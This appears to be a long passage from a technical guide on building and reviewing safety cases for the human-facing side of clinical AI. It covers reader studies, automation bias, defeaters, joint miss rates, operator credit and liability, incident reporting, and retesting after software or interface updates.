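| Readers | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | No AI | Label | Label and box | Late alert |
| Group 2 | Label | Late alert | No AI | Label and box |
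| Group 3 | Label and box | No AI | Late alert | Label |
| Group 4 | Late alert | Label and box | Label | No AI |

Each group reads the sets from A to D, so every display comes first for one group and last for another. No reader sees an image twice, so memory of an image can't affect the results. However, each set needs its own AI-missed cancers, so the team needs about four times as many images or has to compare fewer displays. The precaution is still worthwhile. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports that heatmaps roughly halved automation bias among six radiologists, but AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the heatmaps came last in that experiment, so practice may have contributed.

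For every image, readers should mark the suspicious area and give a decision. Otherwise, a reader who recalls a patient because of a harmless shadow gets credit for finding a cancer elsewhere in the image. The team should report results with and without AI separately for four groups: cancers the AI found, cancers it missed, healthy images it cleared and healthy images it flagged. It should also separate readers by experience, since the average in the aneurysm study hid changes in opposite directions.

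The team has to set its limits before the first reading. A hospital might accept a display only if joint misses fall and readers still find at least 60% of the cancers that the AI misses. If a display meets only the first limit, the hospital could show the AI's result only after the radiologist's initial assessment and repeat the test with new readers.

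## Writing the safety argument for the human-facing layer

A successful reader study doesn't show that a display is safe in use, because in most studies every radiologist gets the AI's results on a working screen and has enough time for each image. A safety case also needs evidence about outages, busy shifts and misunderstandings, and an argument linking all the evidence to the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe.

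### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments for Dstl, a British defence research laboratory. A claim is a statement about a property of the system, and it is only an assumption unless it is justified. Evidence is factual material, such as a test result, and an argument is an explanation of why the evidence justifies the claim.

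In an invented hospital, software flags pneumothorax on adult emergency chest X-rays and a radiologist reads every image. A good top claim is that radiologists who use version 4 of the software on the emergency department's screens miss fewer pneumothoraces than they did without it, and order no more than five extra scans per 1,000 patients. This is better than "the software is safe", which is too vague to test. No single test can support the whole top claim in every condition, so the author divides it into smaller claims.

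When an author divides a claim into smaller ones, the argument needs a side claim that explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. The author can support the side claim by assigning every hazard in the hazard analysis to one of the smaller claims. If a hazard, such as two AI products contradicting each other on the same image, fits none of them, the division is incomplete. Authors often leave side claims out of an outline to keep it short, so a reviewer should ask for them.

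A defeater is a reason why a claim might not be justified. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as radiologists overlooking the flag in a test. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the test using larger monitors than the hospital has. The author should write down possible defeaters before the tests, when there are no bad results to explain away.

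The table divides the top claim for the chest X-ray software into six.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that only looks relevant | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output reaches the screen unchanged and on time | X-rays with known outputs, sent through the working archive and viewer | The model's accuracy | A skipped X-ray looks the same as a negative one |
| The radiologist notices it | Radiologists can say what the software reported after reading a normal list | A log showing that the viewer displayed the flag | Radiologists who open a study by patient name don't see the flag |
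| The radiologist understands what it covers and does not cover | Correct answers about what the software checks, and no rise in other missed findings | A training record | Radiologists miss more rib fractures with the software than without it |
| The radiologist can tell when it is likely to be wrong | Radiologists reject wrong outputs much more often than right ones | A satisfaction survey | Radiologists reject right and wrong outputs equally often |
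| The radiologist has the time, information and authority to disagree | Reading times on busy shifts, and disagreements that changed the report | A policy that the radiologist makes the final decision | A busy shift leaves less time than an independent reading takes |
| Joint performance is acceptable | A reader study with the final display, with separate results for right and wrong outputs | The accuracy of the model or the radiologists alone | Radiologists miss more pneumothoraces with the software than without it |

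### From the model to the radiologist

The hospital tests the output path by comparing what appears on the screen with the model's raw result. The test images should include some with incomplete headers, and the team should disconnect the AI server partway through. If 3,000 images produce no fault, the true fault rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, but only for faults that occur at random. An update to the viewer could hide every later result, so each update is an undercutting defeater (a reason to doubt that the earlier test still supports the safety claim) until the hospital repeats the test.

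A display log cannot show whether anyone looked at the flag. The team could occasionally stop radiologists just after they sign a report and ask what the software had found. The questions have to be rare, because a radiologist who expects one after every image will start to look for the flag. Some of the questions should follow images with no AI result.

Suppose this test shows that radiologists who search for a patient by name miss the flag. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording such a finding. A shortened version might read:

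| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected claim | The radiologist notices the output |
| Defeater | The flag appears only in the worklist, and some radiologists search by name |
| Trigger | A doctor phones about a particular patient |
| Possible harm | Delayed treatment of a pneumothorax that the software found |
| Response | Show the flag beside the image as well, then repeat the test |
| Remaining risk | The older viewer in the operating theatres cannot show the flag |

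The last row is the most useful one for a reviewer, because without it the defeater would look fully resolved once the main viewer had changed.

### Understanding the output and doubting it

A training record shows what people were told, which may differ from what they do. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied readers who had attended a training session on software that marks suspicious areas. The readers had been told to examine the films in the normal way first. The software was meant only to point out areas worth examining, but the results suggest that readers also treated the absence of marks as reassurance that a woman did not have cancer.

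For the chest X-ray software, the team can show radiologists the real screen and ask whether the software has checked for a rib fracture or a lung nodule. Correct answers are necessary but not sufficient, because a radiologist who knows that the software ignores fractures may still search for them less carefully after reading "no pneumothorax". The team therefore also has to compare how many fractures radiologists miss with and without the software.

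Satisfaction surveys can be misleading. In the main experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, the software missed 20 of 30 cancers, about twice its usual share. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed its usual share, and five found its marks more useful than before.

Counting how often radiologists override the software is not enough either. Rejecting 30% of its wrong outputs is no evidence of skill if they also reject 30% of its right ones. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research in which people discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones.

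The team should test how radiologists respond when the system flags cancer separately from how they respond when it flags nothing, because radiologists who have learned to doubt a flag may not have learned to doubt a negative result. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that radiologists took a system's false-alarm rate into account when it found cancer but not when it found none. Ignoring that rate matters less for a negative result, whose reliability depends mainly on how often the system misses cancer.

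### Room to disagree

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. They recommend testing whether reviewers have enough time, expertise, evidence and authority, because a record that a review took place proves little.

A simple calculation can disprove the claim about time. If a radiologist has to read 40 X-rays in an hour, they have an average of 90 seconds for each. If an independent reading takes two minutes on average, the radiologist cannot check every result, even if hospital policy requires it.

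A low override rate may mean that the system is good or that review has become a formality, as Kasneci and Kasneci point out. Inserting known errors helps distinguish the two. A hospital can do this with old images in a separate session, so that no patient receives a wrong report.

Authority also depends on how much effort it takes to use. If the hospital requires a written reason only when a radiologist disagrees with the software, agreeing is always quicker. The hospital could also ask for a reason in a random sample of agreements.

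The safety case has to describe the oversight in enough detail for someone to challenge it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) covers a different kind of system, an AI model that its developer argued was unable to pursue hidden aims. The outside reviewers wrote a "counter-case", an argument meant to refute the original, in which they objected that the safety case relied on human oversight without specifying what it consisted of in practice. A hospital can ask a radiologist from outside the project to write a counter-case.

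### Joint performance and the independence error

The accuracy of a system's parts does not determine the accuracy of the whole system. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that AI and radiologists were about equally sensitive as first readers of mammograms, at 83.6% and 84.3%. After a second reader made the final decision, sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI had read first and 90.7% when a radiologist had. One possible explanation is that second readers became too ready to dismiss the AI's findings because its specificity was much lower.

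Multiplying two separate miss rates can therefore give a result that is far off. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, the model misses 5% of them, and radiologists working alone miss 10%. Multiplying gives 0.5%, or five patients whom both miss. That is correct only if the model and the radiologists fail independently. Splitting the images by difficulty shows why they may not.

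| | Easy images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 |
| Missed by the model | 1% (8 patients) | 21% (42 patients) |
| Missed by radiologists without the software | 5% | 30% |
| Missed by radiologists when the software shows no flag | 15% | 60% |

Most of the images that the model misses are also difficult for people. Working alone, radiologists would miss 5% of the eight easy ones and 30% of the 42 difficult ones, or about 13 patients. When the software is running and shows no flag, automation bias would raise those rates to 15% and 60%, or about 26 patients. That is five times the original estimate, even though the model's miss rate and the radiologists' unaided miss rate were both correct.

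Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, express the effect of difficulty as an extra term:

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the same cases are hard for both the model and the reader. Here it is 0.8 percentage points, which raises the joint miss rate from 0.5% to 1.3%. The formula still assumes that the model's output does not influence the reader, so it cannot account for the further rise to 2.6%. The team needs the reader's miss rate with the software running to explain that rise.

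In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, chest X-ray software detected 93% of distinct lesions but only 50% of obscure ones. When the software pointed out lesions that readers had missed, the readers accepted 74% of the distinct findings and 55% of the obscure ones.

Alberdi and colleagues found automation bias when they compared readers who used detection software with readers who did not. Even after they excluded six cancers that may have been invisible, readers with the software found 33% of the remaining cancers that it had left unmarked, while readers without it found 54%. The groups were not randomly assigned, but both saw the same images, so image difficulty cannot explain the gap.

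The hypothetical radiologists also reject some correct flags. If they reject 2% of the flags for the 950 patients the model finds, they miss another 19, which brings the total to about 45. That is still less than half of the 100 they would miss without the software, so introducing it may be the right decision. But it would be a mistake to use the estimate of five to justify a less accurate model.

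A better model can solve only part of the problem. If radiologists kept rejecting 2% of correct flags, they would still miss 20 of every 1,000 patients that a perfect model correctly flagged. Strigini and colleagues show that the benefit of a better model depends on which errors a developer removes. In their illustrative example, making the software ten times less likely to miss easy cancers lowered the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowered it to 17.1%, because readers depended on the software much more for those cancers.

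Showing the software's result after a first reading, as in the German PRAIM study, helps only if the image viewer enforces that order. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may otherwise look at the image and the software's marks together, perhaps without realising it. Even when the order is enforced, the difficult images remain difficult for both the reader and the software.

### How much credit to give the operator

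The most cautious position is to give the operator no credit and make the system safe without an operator. Automatic protection doesn't get tired or distracted, which is why Boeing changed the 737 MAX so that safe flight no longer depends on a quick emergency response. In some systems, the operator also adds very little. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) models a control room whose alerts are so much better than the operator's own judgement that a rational operator always follows them. The operator then has no independent effect on the outcome, so a safety analysis that counted them as a separate check would count the alert twice.

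Zero credit would keep useful software out of hospitals, however, because image interpretation often benefits from two imperfect readers. In the chest X-ray study, the software missed 13 lesions, 12 of which were found by at least one human reader. A single radiologist would probably have found fewer. Supporters of zero credit can reply that the radiologist would still be there, as a safety margin that the analysis does not count. This reply is reasonable when a machine can do the checking. For example, the viewer can compare the list of X-rays with the list of results and display "not analysed" where a result is missing, so the safety case need not depend on a radiologist noticing a blank. But no simple check can show whether the model has missed a pneumothorax, so the reply is weak for image interpretation.

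Green takes a more flexible position and would give human oversight credit only for what tests have shown. Oversight should be assumed not to work until whoever proposes it proves otherwise. Green suggests starting with experiments on laypeople, which are quick and cheap, then running experiments with the professionals who will use the system, and continuing to check after adoption. For the radiologists, credit would then be based on the measured share of the model's real errors that they catch.

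Tests of how often readers catch a model's errors are small and artificial. Strigini and colleagues note that as readers get used to the software, they may become more complacent or better at detecting its failures. A hospital can allow for the small sample by using the lower end of the confidence interval. If radiologists catch 30 of 50 pneumothoraces that the model missed, their catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%. The safety analysis should use 45%, and only for the display and workload in the test. The interval does not account for habits that develop over months, so the claimed catch rate should also have an expiry date.

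Nancy Leveson's work leads to the deeper objection that nobody can assure the operator and the machine separately. As Dobbe summarises her reasoning, systems that combine people, software and institutions are too interconnected to analyse piece by piece, but not random enough to describe with statistics alone. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study how people work with complex technology, similarly treat the operator and the machine as one "joint cognitive system".

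Dobbe's example is a fatal 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida. The car's vision system could not identify a truck crossing its path, and the NTSB found that the design let the driver rely too much on the automation and stop paying attention for long periods. A separate test of an alert driver would have missed this hazard, because the driver's inattention was partly a response to the car.

Taken literally, this position would also rule out the six claims for the chest X-ray software. A hospital could then learn that the whole system had failed, but not whether to repair the viewer, the label or the staffing. It would also need a new trial after every change. Strigini and colleagues argue that full trials may be infeasible, and that a model of the parts lets analysts use what they know about how people respond to machines. But they accept that a large change in the software may alter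 how people behave. The most practical compromise is to use the separate claims to find faults and a joint test to decide whether to accept the system. The hospital should repeat the joint test after any change that radiologists are likely to notice.

Other critics argue that claims about human oversight mainly move blame to the operator. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a critical tank. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them.

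Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot is left to blame. A safety case that lists "radiologist reviews result" as a barrier can have the same effect, because it identifies in advance who should have prevented any harm to the patient.

Green found a similar pattern in 41 policies on government algorithms. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a "human in the loop" now shifts liability to users while AI providers disclaim responsibility for later harm.

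*Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) warns that clinicians may be held liable for recommendations they had little control over. Under the law of England and Wales, a patient who sued the developer would have to prove a defect in an opaque product, and software sold without hardware did not appear to count as a product. A negligence claim against the doctor is easier to establish. Lawton and colleagues are most worried about systems in which the doctor can only accept or replace a recommendation. They note that most radiology AI instead gives information to a clinician who writes the report. Software that drafts the report would bring radiology closer to the arrangement they criticise.

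One counterargument is that someone has to make the final decision, and a trained clinician who knows the patient is often the right person. The clinician's employer also usually pays any damages. But *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that a lawsuit harms a clinician professionally and personally even when someone else pays, and that developers have little incentive to improve a product if they are never liable for its errors.

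Blame does not always fall on the operator. Elish discusses the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the software, partly because long inquiries had already traced the fault and partly because the technicians could not have known about the malfunction. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when they appear to have had a chance to intervene. A visible warning that is useless in practice may therefore do more to shield the manufacturer from blame than to protect the patient.

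The critics' best point is that responsibility should match control, which can be true even if operators are partly to blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. *What's my role?* (2024) concludes that the driver was blameworthy for failing to watch for collisions. But Uber had not monitored the driver's attention, because it had underestimated how much people relax when they trust an automated system. Blaming only the driver would not have fixed that problem for the next driver.

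*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests considering whether a role expects too much of the nearest operator or gives them conflicting duties. A safety case can check for this in advance by naming who has to keep each claim true. The developer would be responsible for the wording of the label, the hospital for the number of X-rays per hour, and the radiologist for reading each image with reasonable care.

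For the chest X-ray software, the hospital should by default credit radiologists with catching the share of the model's misses that they catch in tests, because their contribution is real and measurable. It should give them no credit for catching errors that a simple software check could catch. If the hospital cannot test the radiologists, it should assume that they catch none of the model's misses and decide whether the software is still worth using.

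### A reviewer's checklist

- Does the top claim name the software version, users, screens and patients it applies to?
- Does every hazard in the hazard analysis fall under one of the smaller claims?
- Which claims would have no support left without training records, surveys, policies and the model's accuracy?
- Who wrote the defeaters, when, and has anyone outside the project tried to add more?
- For each defeater marked as resolved, what risk remains, and who accepted it?
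- Did the joint miss rate come from readings with the software running, or from multiplying two separate rates?
- How often did operators reject right outputs, and how often wrong ones?
- Does the analysis use the pessimistic end of each test result?
- Could a software check replace any step that depends on the operator's attention?
- Which changes to the threshold, display or workload would make the existing tests invalid?
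- Does the person or organisation responsible for each claim control what is needed to keep it true?

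## Watching the interface after release

Even a careful test shows only how people responded on the day of the test. Months later the staff may be busier, the viewer may have been updated, and users will have formed habits. *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* notes that usability rules for medical devices focus on laboratory settings, so a manufacturer can satisfy them without learning how people use its product at work. To learn about use at work, an assessor needs incident reports and the system's records.

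### What incident reports contain

US manufacturers must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and anyone else can file a report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which researchers separated problems with the device from problems with its use. They examined 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 about 25 medical devices that use machine learning.

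| Main problem | Reports | Reports that described harm |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 (93%) | 33 (13%) |
| Use | 18 (7%) | 10 (56%) |

A report of a use problem was thus 4.2 times as likely to describe harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

Most device problems had little to do with machine learning. In 218 reports, the device failed to capture data or captured bad data, often because of a mechanical fault such as a scanner arm that moved by itself. Only 25 reports concerned algorithm errors, and one concerned the output, which was lost to view when a screen froze. Use problems included wrong settings and use outside the device's purpose. In one case, someone planning radiotherapy at home on a small laptop screen apparently clicked the wrong function and moved the target area. A later review missed the change, and the patient received radiation in the wrong place.

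The ratio of 4.2 is weak evidence about how dangerous use problems are. There were only 18 use problems, so the 95% confidence interval for the 56% that involved harm runs from about 31% to 78%. One mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 reports (69%) and 26 of the 43 that described harm, so a different mix of products could have given a different ratio. Manufacturers wrote 241 of the reports, and the researchers had to rely on the causes given in the reports.

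Selection probably also inflates the ratio. Staff notice a broken scanner whether or not it hurts anyone, but they may not discover that someone misread a screen until a patient comes to harm.

In five reports, a consumer electrocardiogram (ECG) device, which records the heart's electrical activity, displayed "normal sinus rhythm" to people who were having heart attacks. The device detects irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, during which the rhythm may be normal. One user put off seeking emergency care because the device "said nothing was wrong". Two others did not delay, and it is unclear from the reports whether the remaining two did.

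The manufacturer blamed user error and pointed to its labelling, which says the device does not detect heart attacks. But a frightened person with chest pain will predictably take "normal" as reassurance about the whole heart. This makes the message an interface hazard, even if every reading was correct. A better message might be "Regular rhythm. This device cannot detect a heart attack", but the manufacturer would have to test whether people with symptoms understood it.

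### Newer reports and recalls

Later studies cover more devices but have similar weaknesses. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five products accounted for over 98% of the reports, and 91% of the reports described malfunctions. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 489 reports, concerning only 36 of 691 devices.

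Recalls, in which a manufacturer removes or corrects a product, reveal some display faults. Lin and colleagues list 113 recalls of 40 devices. The reasons included flipped images, incorrect default reference ranges, a display that was out of sync, and software that could open another patient's images when a user compared scans. An engineer can reproduce these faults without studying users.

Misunderstandings are much rarer in recall records. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, counted the official causes of 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 68 (42%) and use error for two.

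Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, seem to find the opposite, but the two studies are compatible. Chen and colleagues counted the cause of each recall, while Ren and colleagues counted any problem on record for the device. Of 903 devices, 31 had reports or safety notices about usage problems, and manufacturers recalled 12 of those (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). Ren and colleagues write in their abstract that use-related problems "most often triggered recalls", but their data show only an association. A widely used device may attract more reports of every kind and be more likely to be recalled. After adjustment for other factors, devices with usage problems had a recall rate 3.3 times as high as other devices, with a 95% credible interval from 0.97 to 10.7.

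### Why a misread screen seldom appears

Someone has to notice a misreading before anyone can report it. A radiologist who overlooks a nodule because a panel displays "normal" may never learn of the mistake. If someone discovers the mistake, it will probably look like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

The event may also not count as a malfunction. Babic and colleagues imagine software that correctly gives a patient's risk of diabetes in log-odds, which most people cannot easily convert to a probability. A doctor could take a score of 0 to mean no risk, when it means a 50% risk. The software works as designed, so nobody has a malfunction to report. Doctors who ignore an unhelpful product also have no reason to file a report.

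The reports people do file often lack context. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not say whether the reporter was a health professional. Babic and colleagues also found user errors among the reported malfunctions, such as a glucose reading from an expired test strip. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes that device naming systems have no codes for AI, so its researchers had to screen records by hand.

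A lack of reports is therefore poor evidence of safety. The FDA once wrote to healthcare providers out of concern that some did not know the intended use of software that looks for blocked arteries in the brain. The search that produced the 266 reports covered such products but found no reports about them. Even a few reports can matter. Babic and colleagues found only two about a remote patient-monitoring platform, but both were of emergency alerts not reaching the intended recipients.

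Incident data can show that a hazard exists, but not how common it is unless we also know how often people use the device. Gaps in Tesla's crash data cause the same problem. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that AI incident reports include the software version, the input, the output and its uncertainty, the user's response, what happened next and, where possible, the number of uses. A copy of the screen would also be valuable.

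### Records that reveal interface hazards

A hospital can collect most of this information before anything goes wrong. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard for recording each run of a medical model. Each record has nine fields, which cover technical details of the event, the model, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, the model's internal steps, the outputs, the outcomes and the user's feedback. The system opens the record before the model produces any output, so failed runs are recorded too.

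MedLog's output field holds the output intended for the user. The hospital also needs a record from the viewer to detect whether it drops or alters results.

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen showed, when, and under which display version and threshold | Missing, late or altered results | A displayed result may still go unread |
| Time from display to first view and to action | Alerts that arrive too late or wait unread | A fast response may be a reflex click |
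| Overrides, with the user's reason | Errors that users recognise | Users may override correct outputs |
| Cases where the user agreed and the AI later proved wrong | Over-reliance | Nobody finds these cases without checking |
| Muted alerts, who muted them, and what would have sounded | Alarm fatigue, and events missed during the silence | Staff may have muted an alert they were already treating |
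| Age of the input data, and cases with no output | Stale scores and false reassurance | A missing result may have a harmless reason |

In an intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues used the log to study a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average risk score was 0.18 when the latest laboratory test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. A doctor could have taken the falling score as a sign of recovery. An earlier offline test had found only a minor effect, but it had excluded periods with missing measurements. Showing the test's age beside the score would warn the doctor, though the model needs correcting too.

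A tetanus ward in Vietnam recorded whether staff "handled" or "ignored" each alert. Any interaction counted as handling, so the log didn't show whether staff had treated the patient or just clicked the alert away. Staff ignored more alerts for the most severely ill patients, possibly because the danger was already obvious. For one patient, they had dismissed or doubted five alerts in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. Their doubt was understandable, because they had also seen 20 false alerts.

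Records of a model's outputs and of users' actions are most useful together. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a review of 1,469 visits to Kenyan clinics that used a language model for advice. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. The outputs alone would have shown the harmful recommendations, but not that clinicians kept more than half of them in the notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure, so the number of harmful recommendations in the notes is not a measure of harm to patients.

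### What a low override rate means

A low override rate can come from a good model or from inattentive radiologists, and an audit of real cases can tell the two apart. The hospital has independent experts judge every override and a random sample of the cases in which the radiologist agreed. The experts should not see the AI's output or the radiologist's decision. The hospital then calculates:

catch rate = justified overrides / (justified overrides + wrong outputs accepted)

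Here are two invented hospitals, each with 10,000 outputs and 200 overrides.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Justified overrides | 180 | 160 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 | 640 |
| Catch rate | 82% | 20% |

Hospitals A and B both have an override rate of 2%, and most overrides at each are justified. A random sample of 500 accepted outputs from each would show a clear difference, with about two errors at hospital A and 33 at hospital B. But two errors would be too few to estimate hospital A's catch rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 97%, so hospital A would need a larger sample to claim a catch rate of 80% in a safety case.

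The experts have to review the overrides because a disagreement does not show whether the user or the model was wrong. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, cite a study in which AI and people extracted data for hospital quality reports, and nearly half of the discrepancies were human errors. Recording the user's reason for an override helps with this review. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* recommends such a record when a user of prostate imaging software sends a case to a radiologist instead of accepting the output.

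Later outcomes can also mislead an audit. If an alert prompts treatment that prevents a patient's collapse, the alert looks like a false alarm afterwards. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that a useful model can therefore seem to be getting worse. The experts should judge whether what was known at the time justified the alert.

### A new interface for the same model

A hospital can change the interface without changing the model. In Bern, 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already watching the patient closely. These alarms were about as frequent for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated, so the hospital stopped sending them to doctors. This was sensible, but a doctor who didn't know about the change could be reassured by getting no alarm in the first hour, even though the model may have raised one.

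A review limited to the model would miss a change to the interface, because the model's version and accuracy stay the same. The change could be a different label, colour or threshold, or a missing sound, as when Tesla removed the chime from one of its alerts.

Small software corrections need attention for the same reason. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a team that ran new accuracy tests after updating the model's architecture but considered such tests redundant after correcting the code. That may be reasonable for accuracy if a correction leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but the correction could still change what radiologists see.

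### A better model that makes unfamiliar mistakes

Users learn where a model tends to fail. An update can make the model more accurate overall but move its errors to cases where users have learned to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with online workers in a game.

The workers decided whether objects were defective. They could accept an AI's answer or spend time getting a correct one. Accepting a correct AI answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and taking the time to get a correct answer earned nothing. At first the AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as failing on blue squares. Workers could earn money only by learning the pattern.

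Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update caused no new errors (the AI might now fail only on small blue squares, for example), and their teams did better than teams with no update. For others, the AI began to fail on objects it had previously got right, and their teams did worse than teams that kept the less accurate AI. These teams' results stabilised again as the workers learned the new pattern of errors.

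The experiment is now several years old, and its task was artificial. Workers also got immediate feedback, which radiologists seldom get, so radiologists might adjust more slowly. However, radiologists have expertise that the workers lacked and may notice some new errors from the image alone.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users can rely on with a compatibility score:

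compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Researchers found that ordinary training does not ensure a high compatibility score. When they trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000, the area under the curve for predicting deaths in hospital rose from 0.68 to 0.77. The compatibility score was only 40%, so the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Adding a penalty for new errors during training improved compatibility. The first improvements reduced accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce it more.

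Even a high score can hide a dangerous change. Suppose 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax. Radiologists know that the model is unreliable on bedside X-rays, so they catch 80% of its misses there. They trust it on standard X-rays and catch only 20% of its misses.

| | Bedside X-rays (200 patients) | Standard X-rays (800 patients) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the old model | 60 | 8 | 68 |
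| Missed by both old model and radiologist | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Missed by the new model | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Missed by both new model and radiologist | 2 | 32 | 34 |

The new model misses fewer patients, and its compatibility score for these patients could be as high as 97%. But until the radiologists change their habits, the number of patients missed by both the model and the radiologist is nearly twice as high as before. The developer should therefore report new errors separately for cases where users trust the model. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) similarly argues that a model should be more accurate where users are likely to trust it.

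Later work found the same problem in language models. *MUSCLE (2024)* examined "negative flips", cases where an updated model does worse than the old one. The rate of these flips exceeded 60% in some tests, and they were more common when the overall improvement was small. Summaries had many negative flips, partly because they are scored on a continuous scale, where even a slight drop counts.

Telling users that a model has improved may not help them find its new errors. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct an AI player in a simple grid game and then judge whether its updated version was better. Participants tended to assume that it was, although the researchers had told them that updates could make it worse. They judged more accurately after watching the two versions play side by side in a situation chosen to show how they differed. Their own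 corrections had prompted the update, which may have made them more optimistic than a radiologist would be about a vendor's release. Still, release notes with images on which the two versions disagree would probably be more useful than a new accuracy figure.

### When to test again

Software updates are common. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices had received a new software version. A full reader study after each update would be impractical, so the hospital should choose a test that fits what changed.

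| Trigger | Minimum new test |
|---|---|
| New viewer, server or file format | Send known cases through the working system and check the screen |
| New label, colour, sound, position or timing | Ask typical users what the display means, and measure their response |
| New threshold or rule for muting alerts | Run it silently, then measure workload and response to real alerts |
| New model version, even a more accurate one | Compare errors case by case, then test users on the new errors |
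| New patients, equipment or users | Check local accuracy, then repeat the joint test with typical users |
| Higher workload, or another product that alerts the same users | Repeat the response test at the busiest realistic level |

The hospital should also set limits on its monitoring data in advance, and crossing any of them should count as a defeater in the safety case. Suppose the safety case assumes that radiologists catch 45% of the model's misses, but an audit finds that they caught only 6 of 25. If the true rate were still 45%, they would catch 6 or fewer only about 3% of the time, so the hospital should repeat the joint test. A single serious incident in which someone misunderstood the display should also trigger a new test, because waiting for a statistical pattern would expose more patients to the same risk.

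These tests are still needed when a regulator permits changes to a product. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* explains that a predetermined change-control plan can allow specified future changes under continued oversight, while updates outside the plan may need new validation. An assessor should check whether the plan requires only accuracy tests or also tests with users.

To keep working safely while a new test is under way, the hospital can return to the previous version, restrict the software to cases where the evidence still holds, or switch it off. Returning to the old model is also a change for users who have adapted to the new one, so the hospital should tell them which errors to expect again.
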